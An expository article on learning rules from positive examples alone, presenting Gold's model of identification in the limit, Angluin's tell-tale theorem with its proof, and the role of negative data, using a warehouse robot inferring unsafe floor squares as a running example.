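# Tell-tale sets: which classes of rules can be learned from positive examples alone

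## Learning a rule from examples of what it permits

Learning from positive data means working out a rule from examples of what it permits, with no examples of what it forbids. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this task since the 1960s, at first as a model of how children learn a language from the correct sentences they hear. It also comes up in AI safety, when a machine has to infer a limit on its behaviour from records of people who kept to it.

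Suppose a robot carries goods around a warehouse whose floor is divided into numbered squares. Some squares are too weak to bear the robot's weight, and the robot has no plan showing which. It has only a log of the squares that loaded carts have crossed. The staff know which squares are weak and never push a cart over them. After a month, the log contains squares 1 to 6 and 8 to 20. Square 7 may be weak, or nobody may have needed to cross it. If a cart crosses it next month, the log will prove it sound, but no log entry could ever prove it weak.

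Examples of weak squares would settle the matter, but getting each one would mean losing a cart. Robotics researchers also lack examples of what is forbidden. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) includes the case of a quadcopter that must learn what not to fly into.

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum and a 1967 journal article, both titled "Language Identification in the Limit". Zeugmann and Lange write in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages* that many readers took his best-known theorem, an impossibility result, to mean that no interesting class of rules could be learned from positive examples. Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, showed that this was wrong in two papers published in 1980. One of them gave the exact condition, called the tell-tale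 condition, that separates the learnable classes from the rest.

### Gold's model

Gold had sentences in mind, so his items were strings of letters, and he called any set of strings a language. In the mathematics, an item can also be a floor square, an action or a sequence of actions, provided that one can tell items apart and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A rule then corresponds to the set of items it permits. The *hypothesis class* is a countable list of such sets, L₁, L₂, L₃, …, and the *target* is the set on the list that the learner has to find. The learner has the list from the start, and the list contains all the learner's prior knowledge. For the same warehouse, "exactly one square is weak" and "any number of squares may be weak" are different hypothesis classes, and one can be much harder to learn than the other.

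A *text* for a target L, the formal version of positive data, is an endless sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every entry is a member of L and every member of L appears at least once. The members may appear in any order and repeat any number of times, and no program need be able to produce the sequence (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes by Shafer (2021), justifies the completeness requirement as a matter of fairness, since a learner has no hope of finding a set if the teacher never shows one of its members. In the warehouse, the requirement means that a cart will eventually cross every sound square, a strong assumption that may well fail if staff follow fixed routes.

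(The empty set has no text, so the usual convention leaves it out. A rule that permits nothing produces no examples to learn from.)

An *informant* is a richer source that goes through every possible item and labels each one + if it is in the target and − if it is not. For the warehouse, this would be a structural survey that eventually reaches every square.

The *learner* is a function. It takes the evidence so far, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a number i, which stands for the guess that the target is Lᵢ. Then the next item arrives and it guesses again. Nobody ever tells it whether a guess was right. The learner succeeds on a text for L if there is a step N such that

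- from step N on, it returns the same number i every time, and
- Lᵢ = L.

A learner *learns the class in the limit* if it succeeds on every text for every target in the class. The same learner must work for all targets and texts, but the step N may depend on both the target and the text, and we need not be able to bound it in advance.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) uses a slightly weaker standard. The same set can occur under several numbers in the list, and the learner may keep switching between numbers as long as each one stands for the target. The difference doesn't matter for an *unrestricted learner*, which may be any function from data to guesses, even one that no program could compute, because such a learner can always replace its guess with the lowest number that stands for the same set.

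A learner that is a program needs a list of sets that programs can handle. An *indexed family* is a numbered list of sets for which one program decides, given a number i and an item x, whether x is in Lᵢ, the i-th set. Angluin proposed concentrating on such lists, and the restriction is mild. Lange and colleagues give as examples the regular languages and the context-free languages, two standard classes that computer scientists define by simple machines and grammars. The framework is still in use, and *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) uses it to state its problem.

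The model requires the learner to succeed even when the examples come in an order chosen to mislead it, but random order would help very little. Suppose the examples are independent random draws from the target. If a class is learnable in the limit, then some learner's probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of examples, as Charikar and colleagues report from earlier work. If the class is not learnable in the limit, no learner can guarantee that this probability goes to zero at any rate, however slow.

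### Why a single set is always learnable

Any set L₁₇ is learnable on its own, because a learner that returns 17 whatever the evidence is right from the first step on every text for L₁₇ and never changes its answer. This learner succeeds without learning anything from the evidence. In the same sense, a robot built with the weak squares of one building already in its memory "learns" that building, but it is useless in the next one.

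The interesting question is therefore whether a class of sets is learnable, meaning that one learner can tell all its sets apart. Removing sets from a learnable class leaves it learnable, since the old learner still works, but adding sets can make it unlearnable because each one gives the learner another way to go wrong. Even the union of two learnable classes may be unlearnable. For example, the class of all finite sets is learnable, but adding a single infinite set makes it unlearnable (Gold's impossibility result). This may surprise readers from statistical machine learning because, as Charikar and colleagues point out, in the standard theory of classification from labelled examples, the union of finitely many learnable classes is always learnable.

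### A learner for all finite sets

The class of all finite sets is large, but a learner can succeed on it simply by guessing exactly the set of items seen so far.

Suppose the target is {3, 5, 9} and the text begins 5, 3, 5, 9, 3. The guesses are {5}, {3, 5}, {3, 5}, {3, 5, 9}, {3, 5, 9}. The guess never changes after that, because a text contains only elements of the target and all of them have already appeared.

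For the general proof, let L be any finite set and fix any text for it. Each member w of L appears somewhere in the text; let m(w) be the position where it first appears. Since L is finite, there is a largest such position, N. From step N on, the items seen so far are exactly the members of L, so the guess equals L. The learner therefore succeeds on every finite target, changing its guess once for each new member after the first.

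The learner is also a program, and the class is an indexed family. The number of a finite set is the sum of 2ⁿ over its members n, so {3, 5, 9} gets the number 2³ + 2⁵ + 2⁹ = 552. To decide whether 5 belongs to set number 552, a program writes 552 in binary and checks whether the digit for 2⁵ is 1.

A warehouse has finitely many squares, so every possible rule about them is a finite set, and this learner is enough if the log is complete. Its guess is also always a subset of the target, so a robot acting on the guess never enters a weak square, even in the first week. However, the learner never generalizes. If the permitted set is infinite, such as all routes of any length that avoid some square, the learner keeps adding one route at a time and never settles on a final guess.

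### Settling without knowing it

The learner for finite sets reaches the right answer, but it cannot determine when it has. If it declared {3, 5} its final answer after seeing 5 and 3, it would be wrong when the target was {3, 5, 9}, because a text for that set can begin with the same two items. Waiting longer doesn't help, because any finite run of examples is also the beginning of a text for some larger finite set.

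Zeugmann and Lange describe a stricter standard, finite identification, under which the learner must output a single correct hypothesis and stop. The argument above shows that the class of all finite sets cannot be learned under this standard. Learning in the limit still requires the learner to settle on a correct hypothesis eventually, but not to announce that it has done so. Shafer compares this to science, where observations can refute a hypothesis but never finally confirm one. An engineer therefore can't use learnability in the limit to determine when the robot will be ready.

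### Safety constraints as permitted sets

This model represents a safety constraint by its *permitted set*, the set of states or behaviours it allows. The complement is the *forbidden set*. Either set determines the other, so a learner that finds the permitted set has found the constraint.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, describe robots and autonomous cars in much this way. They assume an unknown safe set and try to recover its complement, the unsafe set, from demonstrations that stay within the safe set. They use a set rather than a numerical penalty for bad states because a car must avoid collisions, not trade them off against a quicker trip. For the constraints they concentrate on, a trajectory is unsafe exactly when at least one of its states is in the unsafe set. One safe drive therefore shows that every state the car passed through is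 safe, so a single demonstration supplies many positive examples. (Their method also uses each demonstration's value under a cost function, which a text does not provide.) The wider field is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring from experts' demonstrations the implicit constraints they obey.

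The forbidden set is the complement of the permitted set, so enlarging the permitted set shrinks the forbidden set. A robot that guesses too large a permitted set has missed a prohibition.

### Guessing too little and guessing too much

Let G be the current guess and L the target. If G lacks some member of L, that member will eventually appear in the text and show that G is wrong. Otherwise, G is either L itself or a proper superset of L. If it is a proper superset, every item in the text also belongs to G, so no example can count against it. This error is called *overgeneralization*. An informant would expose it with the first member of G marked with a minus sign, but a text has no minus signs. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls this predicament one-sidedness: "Positive evidence accumulates, but explicit correction never arrives."

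Shafer's number-guessing game shows how a learner can recover from guessing too narrow a rule. The teacher reveals 6 and then 18, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6. The next number, 60, fits that guess, but 14 does not, so the learner switches to the even numbers. If the target were instead the multiples of 6, and the learner guessed the even numbers after seeing 18, every later example would be a multiple of 6 and therefore even, so the learner would never have a reason to change the guess.

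A guess can also be too small in one place and too large in another, which makes correcting it risky. Suppose square 7 is the only weak square, but the robot guesses that square 12 is the only weak one. A cart on square 12 refutes the guess. If the robot then just adds 12 to its permitted squares, it permits the whole floor, and no later entry in the log will show that this is wrong.

Positive examples don't correct the more dangerous kind of error. A robot whose rule is too strict wastes time on detours until it sees a cart take a route the rule forbids, but one whose rule permits too much discovers the error through an accident. The same ambiguity arises with real demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations.

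A natural precaution is to guess the smallest candidate that fits the data, which Zeugmann and Lange discuss as the subset principle. This is not a complete method, because there may be no smallest candidate. If exactly one square is weak and carts have crossed squares 1, 2 and 3, then "all but 4" and "all but 5" both fit, and neither contains the other. But when a smallest candidate exists, guessing it can make the difference between success and failure. In one of Zeugmann and Lange's examples, restated here for a control panel with infinitely many buttons, the candidates are that every button is permitted, that only button 1 is, that only button 2 is, and so on.

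A learner that always guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the data cannot learn the whole class. If "every button" heads the list, the learner guesses it immediately and never changes its guess, even when the target is button 4 alone and the text reads 4, 4, 4, … forever. Moving "every button" further down does not help, because only finitely many single buttons can come before it and the learner fails on each of the others. A more careful learner guesses the one button it has seen and switches to "every button" only when a second, different button appears. It learns the whole class with at most one change of mind. Two different buttons are enough because no smaller candidate contains both. Angluin called a finite sample with this property a tell-tale.

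## The tell-tale theorem and its proof

Whether a sample is a tell-tale depends on the whole hypothesis class. In the control-panel example, buttons 3 and 8 are enough for "every button" because no other rule in the class contains both. If the class also included {3, 8}, a learner that had seen only those two buttons could no longer safely guess "every button" and would have to wait for a third.

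Let L be a set in a hypothesis class. A *tell-tale* for L is a finite set T with two properties:

- T ⊆ L, so every member of T is a member of L.
- No set L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L, where ⊊ means "is a proper subset of".

In words, every candidate smaller than L lacks at least one member of T. (Here and below, "smaller" means a proper subset, and "larger" means a proper superset.) Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller candidate.

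Many tell-tales are easy to find. If L is finite, it is its own tell-tale, since no proper subset of L contains all of L. If the class contains no proper subset of L, any finite subset of L is a tell-tale, even the empty set. If the class contains only finitely many proper subsets of L, we can form a tell-tale by choosing, for each of them, an item of L that it lacks. So every set in a finite class has a tell-tale. L can lack one only if it is infinite and the class contains infinitely many of its proper subsets.

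### The theorem for unrestricted learners

**Theorem.** An unrestricted learner can learn a countable class in the limit from text if and only if every set in the class has a tell-tale.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, state the theorem in this form and credit it to Angluin. Her 1980 theorem concerns learners that are programs working on indexed families, and it also requires that some program, given any set's number, can list the members of a tell-tale for that set. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, stress that an algorithm needs more than the existence of tell-tales. The version for unrestricted learners concerns only how the sets in the class overlap. No learner, however much computing power it has, can learn a class that fails this version's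 condition.

Restricting the theorem to countable classes excludes no learnable class. There are only countably many finite sequences of items, and a learner makes one guess for each, so it can guess at most countably many sets. Kleinberg and Wei use this argument to show that no learner succeeds on an uncountable class.

### A learner built from tell-tales

Suppose every set on the list L₁, L₂, L₃, … has a tell-tale, and choose one for each: T₁, T₂, T₃, … Write Sₙ for the set of items among the first n entries of the text. After n entries, the learner returns the lowest number k for which

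Tₖ ⊆ Sₙ ⊆ Lₖ.

If no number qualifies, it returns 0, meaning "no guess yet". The left-hand condition requires every element of the candidate's tell-tale to have appeared in the data. The right-hand condition requires the candidate to contain all the data.

To see that this learner succeeds, let L be the target, take any text for L, and let j be the lowest number with Lⱼ = L. All the data come from L, so Sₙ ⊆ Lⱼ at every step. The set Tⱼ is a finite subset of L, so all its members have appeared in the text by some step. From that step on, j always qualifies, and the learner can go wrong only by choosing a lower number.

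For any k below j, Lₖ is a wrong candidate, because j is the lowest number for L. Either L has a member that Lₖ lacks, or every member of L is also in Lₖ.

- If L has a member w that Lₖ lacks, then w eventually appears in the text and refutes Lₖ for good.
- If it has none, Lₖ is a proper superset of L, and no example will ever refute it. But its tell-tale cannot lie wholly inside L. If it did, L would be a candidate that contains Tₖ and is smaller than Lₖ, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids. So some member of Tₖ lies outside L, the text never shows that member, and k never qualifies.

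Only finitely many numbers lie below j, so after some step the learner has ruled out all of them and Tⱼ is complete. From then on, the learner returns j. This proves the "if" half of the theorem.

In the second case, the missing member of the tell-tale keeps the learner from overgeneralizing. This holds at every step, so this learner never guesses a proper superset of the target, even before it settles.

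A robot that uses the learner can still enter a weak square before the learner settles on the correct rule. Suppose the floor is endless and exactly one square is weak. No candidate is smaller than another, so every tell-tale can be empty. The learner guesses that the weak square is the lowest-numbered one no cart has crossed, and Shafer uses this learner to show that the class is learnable. If square 7 is weak and carts have so far crossed only 1, 2 and 3, the learner guesses square 4 and permits square 7 until carts have crossed squares 4, 5 and 6.

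The learner also needs a log without errors. If one false entry records a crossing of square 7, the correct candidate no longer contains all the data, and the learner will never return to it. Mehrotra and colleagues encountered this sensitivity while studying differential privacy, a guarantee that changing a single record barely changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. Learners such as this one track which candidates fit all the data, and swapping one example can change that collection drastically. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that if the examples may come in any order, no learner with this guarantee can learn a class in which one infinite set lies inside another. If the examples are independent random draws, a private learner exists exactly when every set has a tell-tale. The private learner scores candidates instead of eliminating them, and penalizes a candidate for each example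 it doesn't contain and for a tell-tale that has not yet appeared.

### A run on the multiples of k

For each positive whole number k, let Lₖ be the set of its positive multiples: k, 2k, 3k and so on. Each set contains infinitely many other candidates. For example, the multiples of 6 include the multiples of 12, 18 and 24. Picking a different missing item for each smaller candidate would therefore give an infinite set.

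A single item can rule out every smaller candidate. If Lₖ is the set of multiples of k, then {k} is a tell-tale for Lₖ. When another candidate Lₘ contains k, m divides k, so every multiple of k is also a multiple of m. Lₘ therefore contains all of Lₖ and cannot be a proper subset of it.

With these tell-tales, k qualifies when k has appeared and every number seen so far is a multiple of k. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the text begins 12, 30, 18, 6.

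| Step | New item | Numbers that qualify | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | multiples of 12 |
| 2 | 30 | none, since neither of 12 and 30 divides the other | no guess |
| 3 | 18 | none, since none of 12, 18 and 30 divides the other two | no guess |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | multiples of 6 |

The guess never changes again, because a number could replace 6 only if it appeared in the text and divided 6. Every number in the text is a multiple of 6, and the only multiple of 6 that divides 6 is 6 itself.

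A learner that always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the data can learn the class faster. On the same text it returns 12, 6, 6, 6, so it is right from the second step. This works because {12, 30} is also a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The only candidates that contain both numbers are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the target. In general, a finite set of multiples of 6 is a tell-tale for the target exactly when its greatest common divisor is 6.

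The choice of tell-tales and the way the learner searches the list affect its speed but not its eventual success. Shafer's version, which is meant for programs, checks only the first n candidates at step n. On this text it would make no guess before step 6, when it first checks L₆.

### What a tell-tale leaves open

After step 4 the learner guesses correctly, but four candidates still contain all the data: the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 6. The tell-tale {6} rules out every candidate that is a proper subset of the target, such as the multiples of 12, and some others, such as the multiples of 4, but none that contain the target. If the target were the multiples of 3, the text could begin with the same four numbers and continue with 3, and the learner would change its guess to the multiples of 3.

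The learner therefore can't stop just because it has seen a complete tell-tale. Its guess is reasonable because no smaller candidate could be the target, but a larger one still could. The one exception in this class is when the number 1 appears. The target must then be the set of all positive whole numbers, because no other candidate contains 1.

Mehrotra and colleagues informally describe a tell-tale as a finite "finger-print" that distinguishes a set from any other that contains the tell-tale. Their formal definition is the usual one, but the comparison overstates what a tell-tale does, because a fingerprint identifies one person, while the tell-tale {6} is contained in four candidates.

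The set {6} meets a stronger condition than a tell-tale must, because every candidate that contains it contains all the multiples of 6. A finite subset with this property is called a *characteristic set*. Once a characteristic set has appeared, the only rivals left are larger than L, whereas an ordinary tell-tale may also leave rivals that overlap L without containing it. On the endless floor with exactly one weak square, every finite sample from "all but 7" also fits other candidates, none of which contains "all but 7". The sets in this class therefore have no characteristic sets, but the class is still learnable. Lange and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that characteristic sets are sufficient for learning but not necessary. The learner can eventually rule out each overlapping rival, because the rival lacks some member of the target and that member eventually appears in the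 text.

### Locking sequences

The other half of the theorem starts from a learner that succeeds on the class and shows that every set in the class must have a tell-tale. The learner may work in any way. It need not use tell-tales, and its guesses may depend on the order of the examples or on how often they repeat. The proof uses an idea from *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference* (Blum and Blum, 1975). For each set it can learn, a successful learner has some finite run of examples after which no further examples from that set can change its guess.

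Fix a learner and a set L. A *locking sequence* for L is a finite sequence s of members of L such that

- after s, the learner's guess is a number that stands for L, and
- after s followed by any finite sequence of members of L, the guess is still that same number.

Whether a sequence is a locking sequence depends on the learner as well as the set. For the tell-tale learner in the table, the one-item sequence 6 is a locking sequence for the multiples of 6. The sequence 12, 30 is not, because the learner has no guess after 12, 30 and makes one when 6 arrives. For the learner that computes greatest common divisors, 12, 30 is also a locking sequence for that set.

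A locked learner keeps its guess whatever members of L it sees next. This is a stronger condition than having settled on one text, which only requires the learner to keep its guess as that text continues.

**Lemma.** If a learner succeeds on every text for L, it has a locking sequence for L.

The proof supposes that there is no locking sequence and then builds a text on which the learner fails.

The first step is to show that the learner's guess can always be changed. Let s be any finite sequence of members of L, and let g be the guess after s. Suppose no continuation with members of L could change g. Appending a complete text for L to s gives another text for L, on which the learner returns g forever after s. Since the learner succeeds on every text for L, g must stand for L. But then s is a locking sequence, and there are none. So for every s there is a finite sequence of members of L that,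 appended to s, changes the learner's guess. Shafer calls this sequence unlock(s).

Now take any text p₁, p₂, p₃, … for L and build a new sequence q in rounds:

1. Write down p₁. Then append an unlocking sequence for what is written so far.
2. Append p₂. Then append an unlocking sequence for the whole of what is now written.
3. Do the same with p₃, and continue in this way forever.

Every entry of q is a member of L, and every member of L appears in q because q includes every entry of the original text. So q is a text for L. But the learner changes its guess on q at least once in every round, so it never settles. This contradicts the assumption that the learner succeeds on every text for L, so a locking sequence must exist.

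The argument requires the learner to succeed on every text, including one designed to make it fail. It does not show that every text begins with a locking sequence. Suppose the list contains only the set of all positive whole numbers, listed twice as L₁ and L₂. The learner returns 1 as long as the data read 1, 2, 3, 4, … in order, and returns 2 from the first departure onwards. On the ordered text it settles on 1, which is correct, but at every step an item out of order would switch its guess to 2. The learner does have locking sequences, such as the one-item sequence 5, but the ordered text does not begin with any of them.

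### From a locking sequence to a tell-tale

Suppose a learner learns the whole class. Let L be any set in the class, let s be a locking sequence for L, and let T be the set of items in s. Then T is a finite subset of L. We must still show that no set in the class that is a proper subset of L contains T.

Suppose some L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. Now the learner sees s, followed by a complete text for L′. Every item in s belongs to L′, so the whole sequence is a text for L′. Every item in the sequence also belongs to L, so after s the learner guesses L forever. It therefore fails to learn L′, which contradicts the assumption that it learns the whole class. So T is a tell-tale for L, which proves the theorem.

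Shafer concludes that only overgeneralization can make a class unlearnable. This is true for unrestricted learners, because the learner in the table succeeds if every set in the class has a finite sample that guards against overgeneralization, and every learner fails if some set has no such sample.

The two halves of the proof together also show that the order of the examples doesn't matter. If any unrestricted learner can learn a class, then the sets in that class have tell-tales, so the tell-tale learner, which looks only at which items have appeared, can learn it too. In the warehouse, an unrestricted learner can therefore ignore the dates in the log and the number of times a cart crossed each square. Lange and colleagues report that programs cannot always ignore so much, because they can learn some classes only by taking account of how long the sequence of examples is.

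### A set without a tell-tale

If *at most* one square of the endless floor is weak, rather than exactly one, the class still contains "all but square i" for every i, but it also contains "every square is sound". This new candidate has no tell-tale, because for any finite set T of squares the carts have crossed, some square i lies outside T, and "all but square i" then contains T and is a proper subset of the whole floor. By the theorem, no learner can learn the class.

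Charikar and colleagues show directly how to defeat any learner on the same class, with the integers as items. In the warehouse version, an adversary picks a square n₁ and shows the others in order, as if n₁ were the weak one. The learner must eventually guess "all but n₁", or it fails on that target. The adversary then shows the first square it has not yet shown, picks a new unshown square n₂, and continues as if n₂ were the weak one until the learner guesses "all but n₂". By repeating this forever, the adversary shows every square, so the sequence is a text for "every square is sound", but the learner guesses something else infinitely many times.

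On a real floor the class is finite and therefore learnable, but the difficulty remains. If the floor has 10,000 squares, the only tell-tale for "every square is sound" is the full set, because if any square is left out, the candidate on which only that square is weak contains all the rest. A robot that follows the tell-tale learner will therefore not conclude that the whole floor is safe until carts have crossed every square.

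One repair, which Charikar and colleagues study, is to let the learner return a list of k guesses at each step. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, the list always includes a correct guess. Two guesses are enough for the floor with at most one weak square. One is always "every square is sound", and the other is "every square but i is sound", where i is the lowest-numbered square that no cart has crossed. Charikar and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with k guesses exactly when it is the union of k classes that are each learnable with one. They also give a condition on tell-tales for every k, which for k = 1 is Angluin's condition.

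A robot can use such a list by entering only the squares that every guess on it permits. Once the list always includes the right guess, the robot never enters a weak square. The drawbacks are that, on this floor, the robot avoids one square that may be sound at any given time, and that it never settles on the rule itself.

### Limits of smaller sets

The floor with at most one weak square also illustrates Kleinberg and Wei's restatement of the theorem. They treat the candidates in a class as points in a space and use topology, which deals with nearness and limits without measuring distances. For each finite set F of items, the candidates that contain F form a basic open set, which is a neighbourhood of each candidate L in it. A larger F gives a tighter neighbourhood. L is a *limit* of a collection of other candidates if every neighbourhood of L contains one of them.

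"Every square is sound" is a limit of the candidates "all but i" in this sense. Any finite part of the floor is contained in "all but i" if i is a square outside that part.

Kleinberg and Wei prove that a class is learnable in the limit from text if and only if it is countable and its space is a *T_D space*. A space is T_D if, for every point L, removing L from the closure of {L} leaves a closed set.

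- The closure of {L} consists of every candidate M whose neighbourhoods all contain L. That happens when every finite part of M is also part of L, which is to say when M ⊆ L. The closure is therefore L together with all the smaller candidates inside it.
- With L removed, only the smaller candidates remain. For this collection to be closed, it must contain all its own limits. A limit of subsets of L is again a subset of L, because a set with some item x outside L has a neighbourhood, the candidates that contain x, with no subset of L in it. So the only limit that could be missing is L itself.
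- The condition therefore amounts to this: no set in the class is a limit of its own proper subsets in the class.

If L is not such a limit, some neighbourhood of L contains no smaller candidate, and the finite set F that defines this neighbourhood is a tell-tale. The T_D condition is the tell-tale condition in different words, so the restatement does not make any new class learnable, but it does place learnable classes in a standard ranking of spaces by how well open sets separate their points.

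The T_D condition lies between a weaker one, T₀, and a stronger one, T₁. Every hypothesis class satisfies T₀, because two different sets always differ in some item. A class satisfies T₁ exactly when no candidate lies inside another, as in the case of exactly one weak square. Kleinberg and Wei show that the T₁ classes are exactly those in which the learner can eventually rule out at least one of any two candidates for certain. The multiples of k satisfy T_D but not T₁. If the target is the multiples of 6, no amount of data will rule out the multiples of 3, but the learner still succeeds.

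Whether a class satisfies the T_D condition can depend on a single item. The class with at most one missing number is unlearnable, but Kleinberg and Wei make it learnable by adding an extra item, −1, to the full set only, which gives that set the tell-tale {−1}. In the warehouse, −1 could be an inspector's certificate that staff file in the log if and only if every square is sound. A text must include every member of the target, so the certificate will eventually appear if the floor is sound, and a learner can assume that one square is weak until it does. If staff might forget to file the certificate when the floor is sound, the class is unlearnable again.

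## All finite sets plus one infinite set, with and without negative examples

Gold's impossibility theorem states that no learner can learn a class from text if the class contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. A much smaller class already shows the difficulty. Its candidates are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set ℕ of all natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a program sends requests to an online service that may have an undocumented daily limit. The service either accepts at most n requests a day, for some n, or has no limit. The program has a log of how many requests other users sent on days when the service accepted them all. If the limit is 5, the log will eventually contain every number from 0 to 5 and never a larger one. If there is no limit, every number will eventually appear.

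### A text that defeats every learner

An adversary can defeat any learner on this class. It shows 0 over and over until the learner guesses {0}, then 1 until the learner guesses {0, 1}, then 2 until the learner guesses {0, 1, 2}, and so on.

If at some stage the learner never makes the guess that the adversary is waiting for, the sequence repeats some number n forever. It is then a text for {0, …, n}, and the learner fails on that target. Otherwise every wait ends and every natural number appears, so the sequence is a text for ℕ. The learner fails on this target too, because it guesses a new finite set at every stage and never settles on one guess.

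Cleverer learners also fail. One that switches to ℕ after seeing a thousand different numbers fails on {0, …, 999} and on every larger finite set. Another guesses ℕ whenever the latest number is a new maximum, and otherwise guesses the set of numbers seen so far. This learner succeeds on every finite target, and it is right from the start on the text 0, 1, 2, 3, … for ℕ. But on 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, …, which is also a text for ℕ, it changes its guess at every step.

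### The missing tell-tale

The tell-tale theorem gives the same result in two lines. Take any non-empty finite set T of natural numbers and let m be its largest member. Then {0, …, m} contains T and is a proper subset of ℕ, so T is not a tell-tale for ℕ. (The empty set fails too, since every candidate contains it.)

Every set in the class except ℕ has a tell-tale, and {n} is one for {0, …, n}. Without ℕ, the class is learnable, because the learner can guess all the numbers up to the largest it has seen. Removing some of the finite sets doesn't give ℕ a tell-tale if infinitely many remain. For example, if the limit can only be 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, or absent, any finite log still fits some limit. However, if the provider states that any limit is at most 10,000, one day with 10,001 accepted requests shows that there is none, so {10,001} is a tell-tale for ℕ.

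The argument works for any endless chain of candidates L₁ ⊊ L₂ ⊊ L₃ ⊊ … whose union L is also in the class. Each member of a finite set T ⊆ L belongs to some set in the chain, and the largest of these finitely many sets contains all of T. Gold's theorem follows because, if L is infinite and the class contains every finite set, the sets made up of the first member of L, its first two members, its first three and so on form such a chain.

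Many familiar classes can't be learned from text for this reason. A set of strings is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize its members while reading them from left to right. Every finite set of strings is regular, because the machine can store a finite list in its states, and so is the infinite set of all strings. So no learner can learn the class of all regular sets from text. The context-free sets, whose grammars can also describe nested structure such as matching brackets, include all the regular ones, so they can't be learned as a class either. Lange and colleagues call the result disappointing, since both classes matter in many applications. Many rules about sequences of actions, for example, are regular. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) starts from this result and studies an easier task, in which the learner must eventually produce new members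 of the target but need not identify it.

### Learning from labelled examples

With an informant, which labels every item + or −, the difficulty disappears, and not only for this class.

**Theorem (Gold).** From an informant, an unrestricted learner can learn every countable class in the limit, and a program can learn every indexed family.

The learner guesses the lowest-numbered candidate that contains every item labeled + and no item labeled − so far. This method is called *identification by enumeration*.

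To see that it works, let j be the lowest number for which Lⱼ is the target L. Every label agrees with Lⱼ, so the learner never rules it out. For any k below j, Lₖ differs from L, so some item belongs to exactly one of the two sets. The informant eventually shows that item with its correct label, which rules out Lₖ. Only finitely many numbers lie below j, so the learner eventually rules them all out and returns j from then on. Its guess only moves up the list, so it changes at most j − 1 times.

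For an indexed family, a program can check each candidate against each label, and its search always ends because j itself qualifies. If the labels come from a set outside the class, the search may run forever. Lange and colleagues' proof avoids this by alternating the candidates with all the finite sets. The search then always ends, because the set of items labelled + so far is finite and fits the labels.

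### The same rule on both kinds of data

Suppose the list begins with ℕ and continues {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, …, and the target is {0, …, 5}. A learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the data. On a text, it guesses ℕ at the first step and never changes, because every number in the text belongs to ℕ. On an informant that begins 3+, 0+, 8−, 5+, 6−, it switches from ℕ to {0, 1, 2, 3} at 8−, then to {0, …, 5} at 5+, and keeps that guess from then on.

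| Step | New item | Candidates left | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3+ | {0, …, 3} and everything larger | ℕ |
| 2 | 0+ | the same | ℕ |
| 3 | 8− | {0, …, 3} to {0, …, 7} | {0, …, 3} |
| 4 | 5+ | {0, …, 5} to {0, …, 7} | {0, …, 5} |
| 5 | 6− | {0, …, 5} | {0, …, 5} |

The guess {0, …, 3} at step 3 is too small, and the positive example 5 corrects it. Only the guess ℕ needs a negative example to correct it, because overgeneralization is the one error that positive examples cannot reveal.

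The learner needs only finitely many negative examples, because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. For each of these that is a proper superset of the target, the learner needs one item that the candidate wrongly permits. With these negative examples and a text, identification by enumeration succeeds, and further negative examples do no harm. For the class above, one negative example is enough, because ℕ is the only larger candidate that comes before {0, …, n}. Once a single refused request shows that a limit exists, the program can learn the limit from the log.

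### Which negative examples help

Any negative example helps with this class, because it rules out ℕ, which contains every number. If the candidates are instead {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and so on, together with the set of all even numbers, the learner needs a negative example that is even. Learning that 1 is not in the set rules out nothing, since no candidate contains 1.

Jain and Kinber's survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (2007) examines how much difference the choice makes. It reports a theorem of Takeshi Shinohara's about a learner that receives a text and at least n negative examples, which may be any non-members of the target. If every set in the class has at least n non-members, these examples make no additional class learnable, because the learner can supply them itself. It treats the n lowest-numbered items it has not yet seen as negative examples. Any that belong to the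 target will eventually appear in the text, and the learner then replaces them. After finitely many replacements, all n are true non-members.

Carefully chosen negative examples help far more. Motoki's *Inductive inference from all positive and some negative data* studied learners whose data is certain to include a particular set of negative examples, called an "advisor", and may include other negative examples. Some classes that can't be learned from positive examples alone become learnable with advisors of at most one item each. One is the even-number class, where the advisor for the target {0, 2, …, 2n} is {2n + 2}.

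Baliga, Case and Jain (1995), in *Language learning with some negative information*, found that if a teacher may choose exactly which negative examples to show, two are enough for a single learner to learn every set whose members some program can list. The result relies on a coding trick, in which the teacher chooses a non-member whose number encodes a program for the target. To block this trick, they also considered a model in which other negative examples may be mixed in, so that the learner cannot tell which one encodes the program. In that model, a finite number of chosen examples for each target makes exactly the same classes learnable as a full informant does. If the number has a fixed bound, raising the bound by one always makes more classes learnable.

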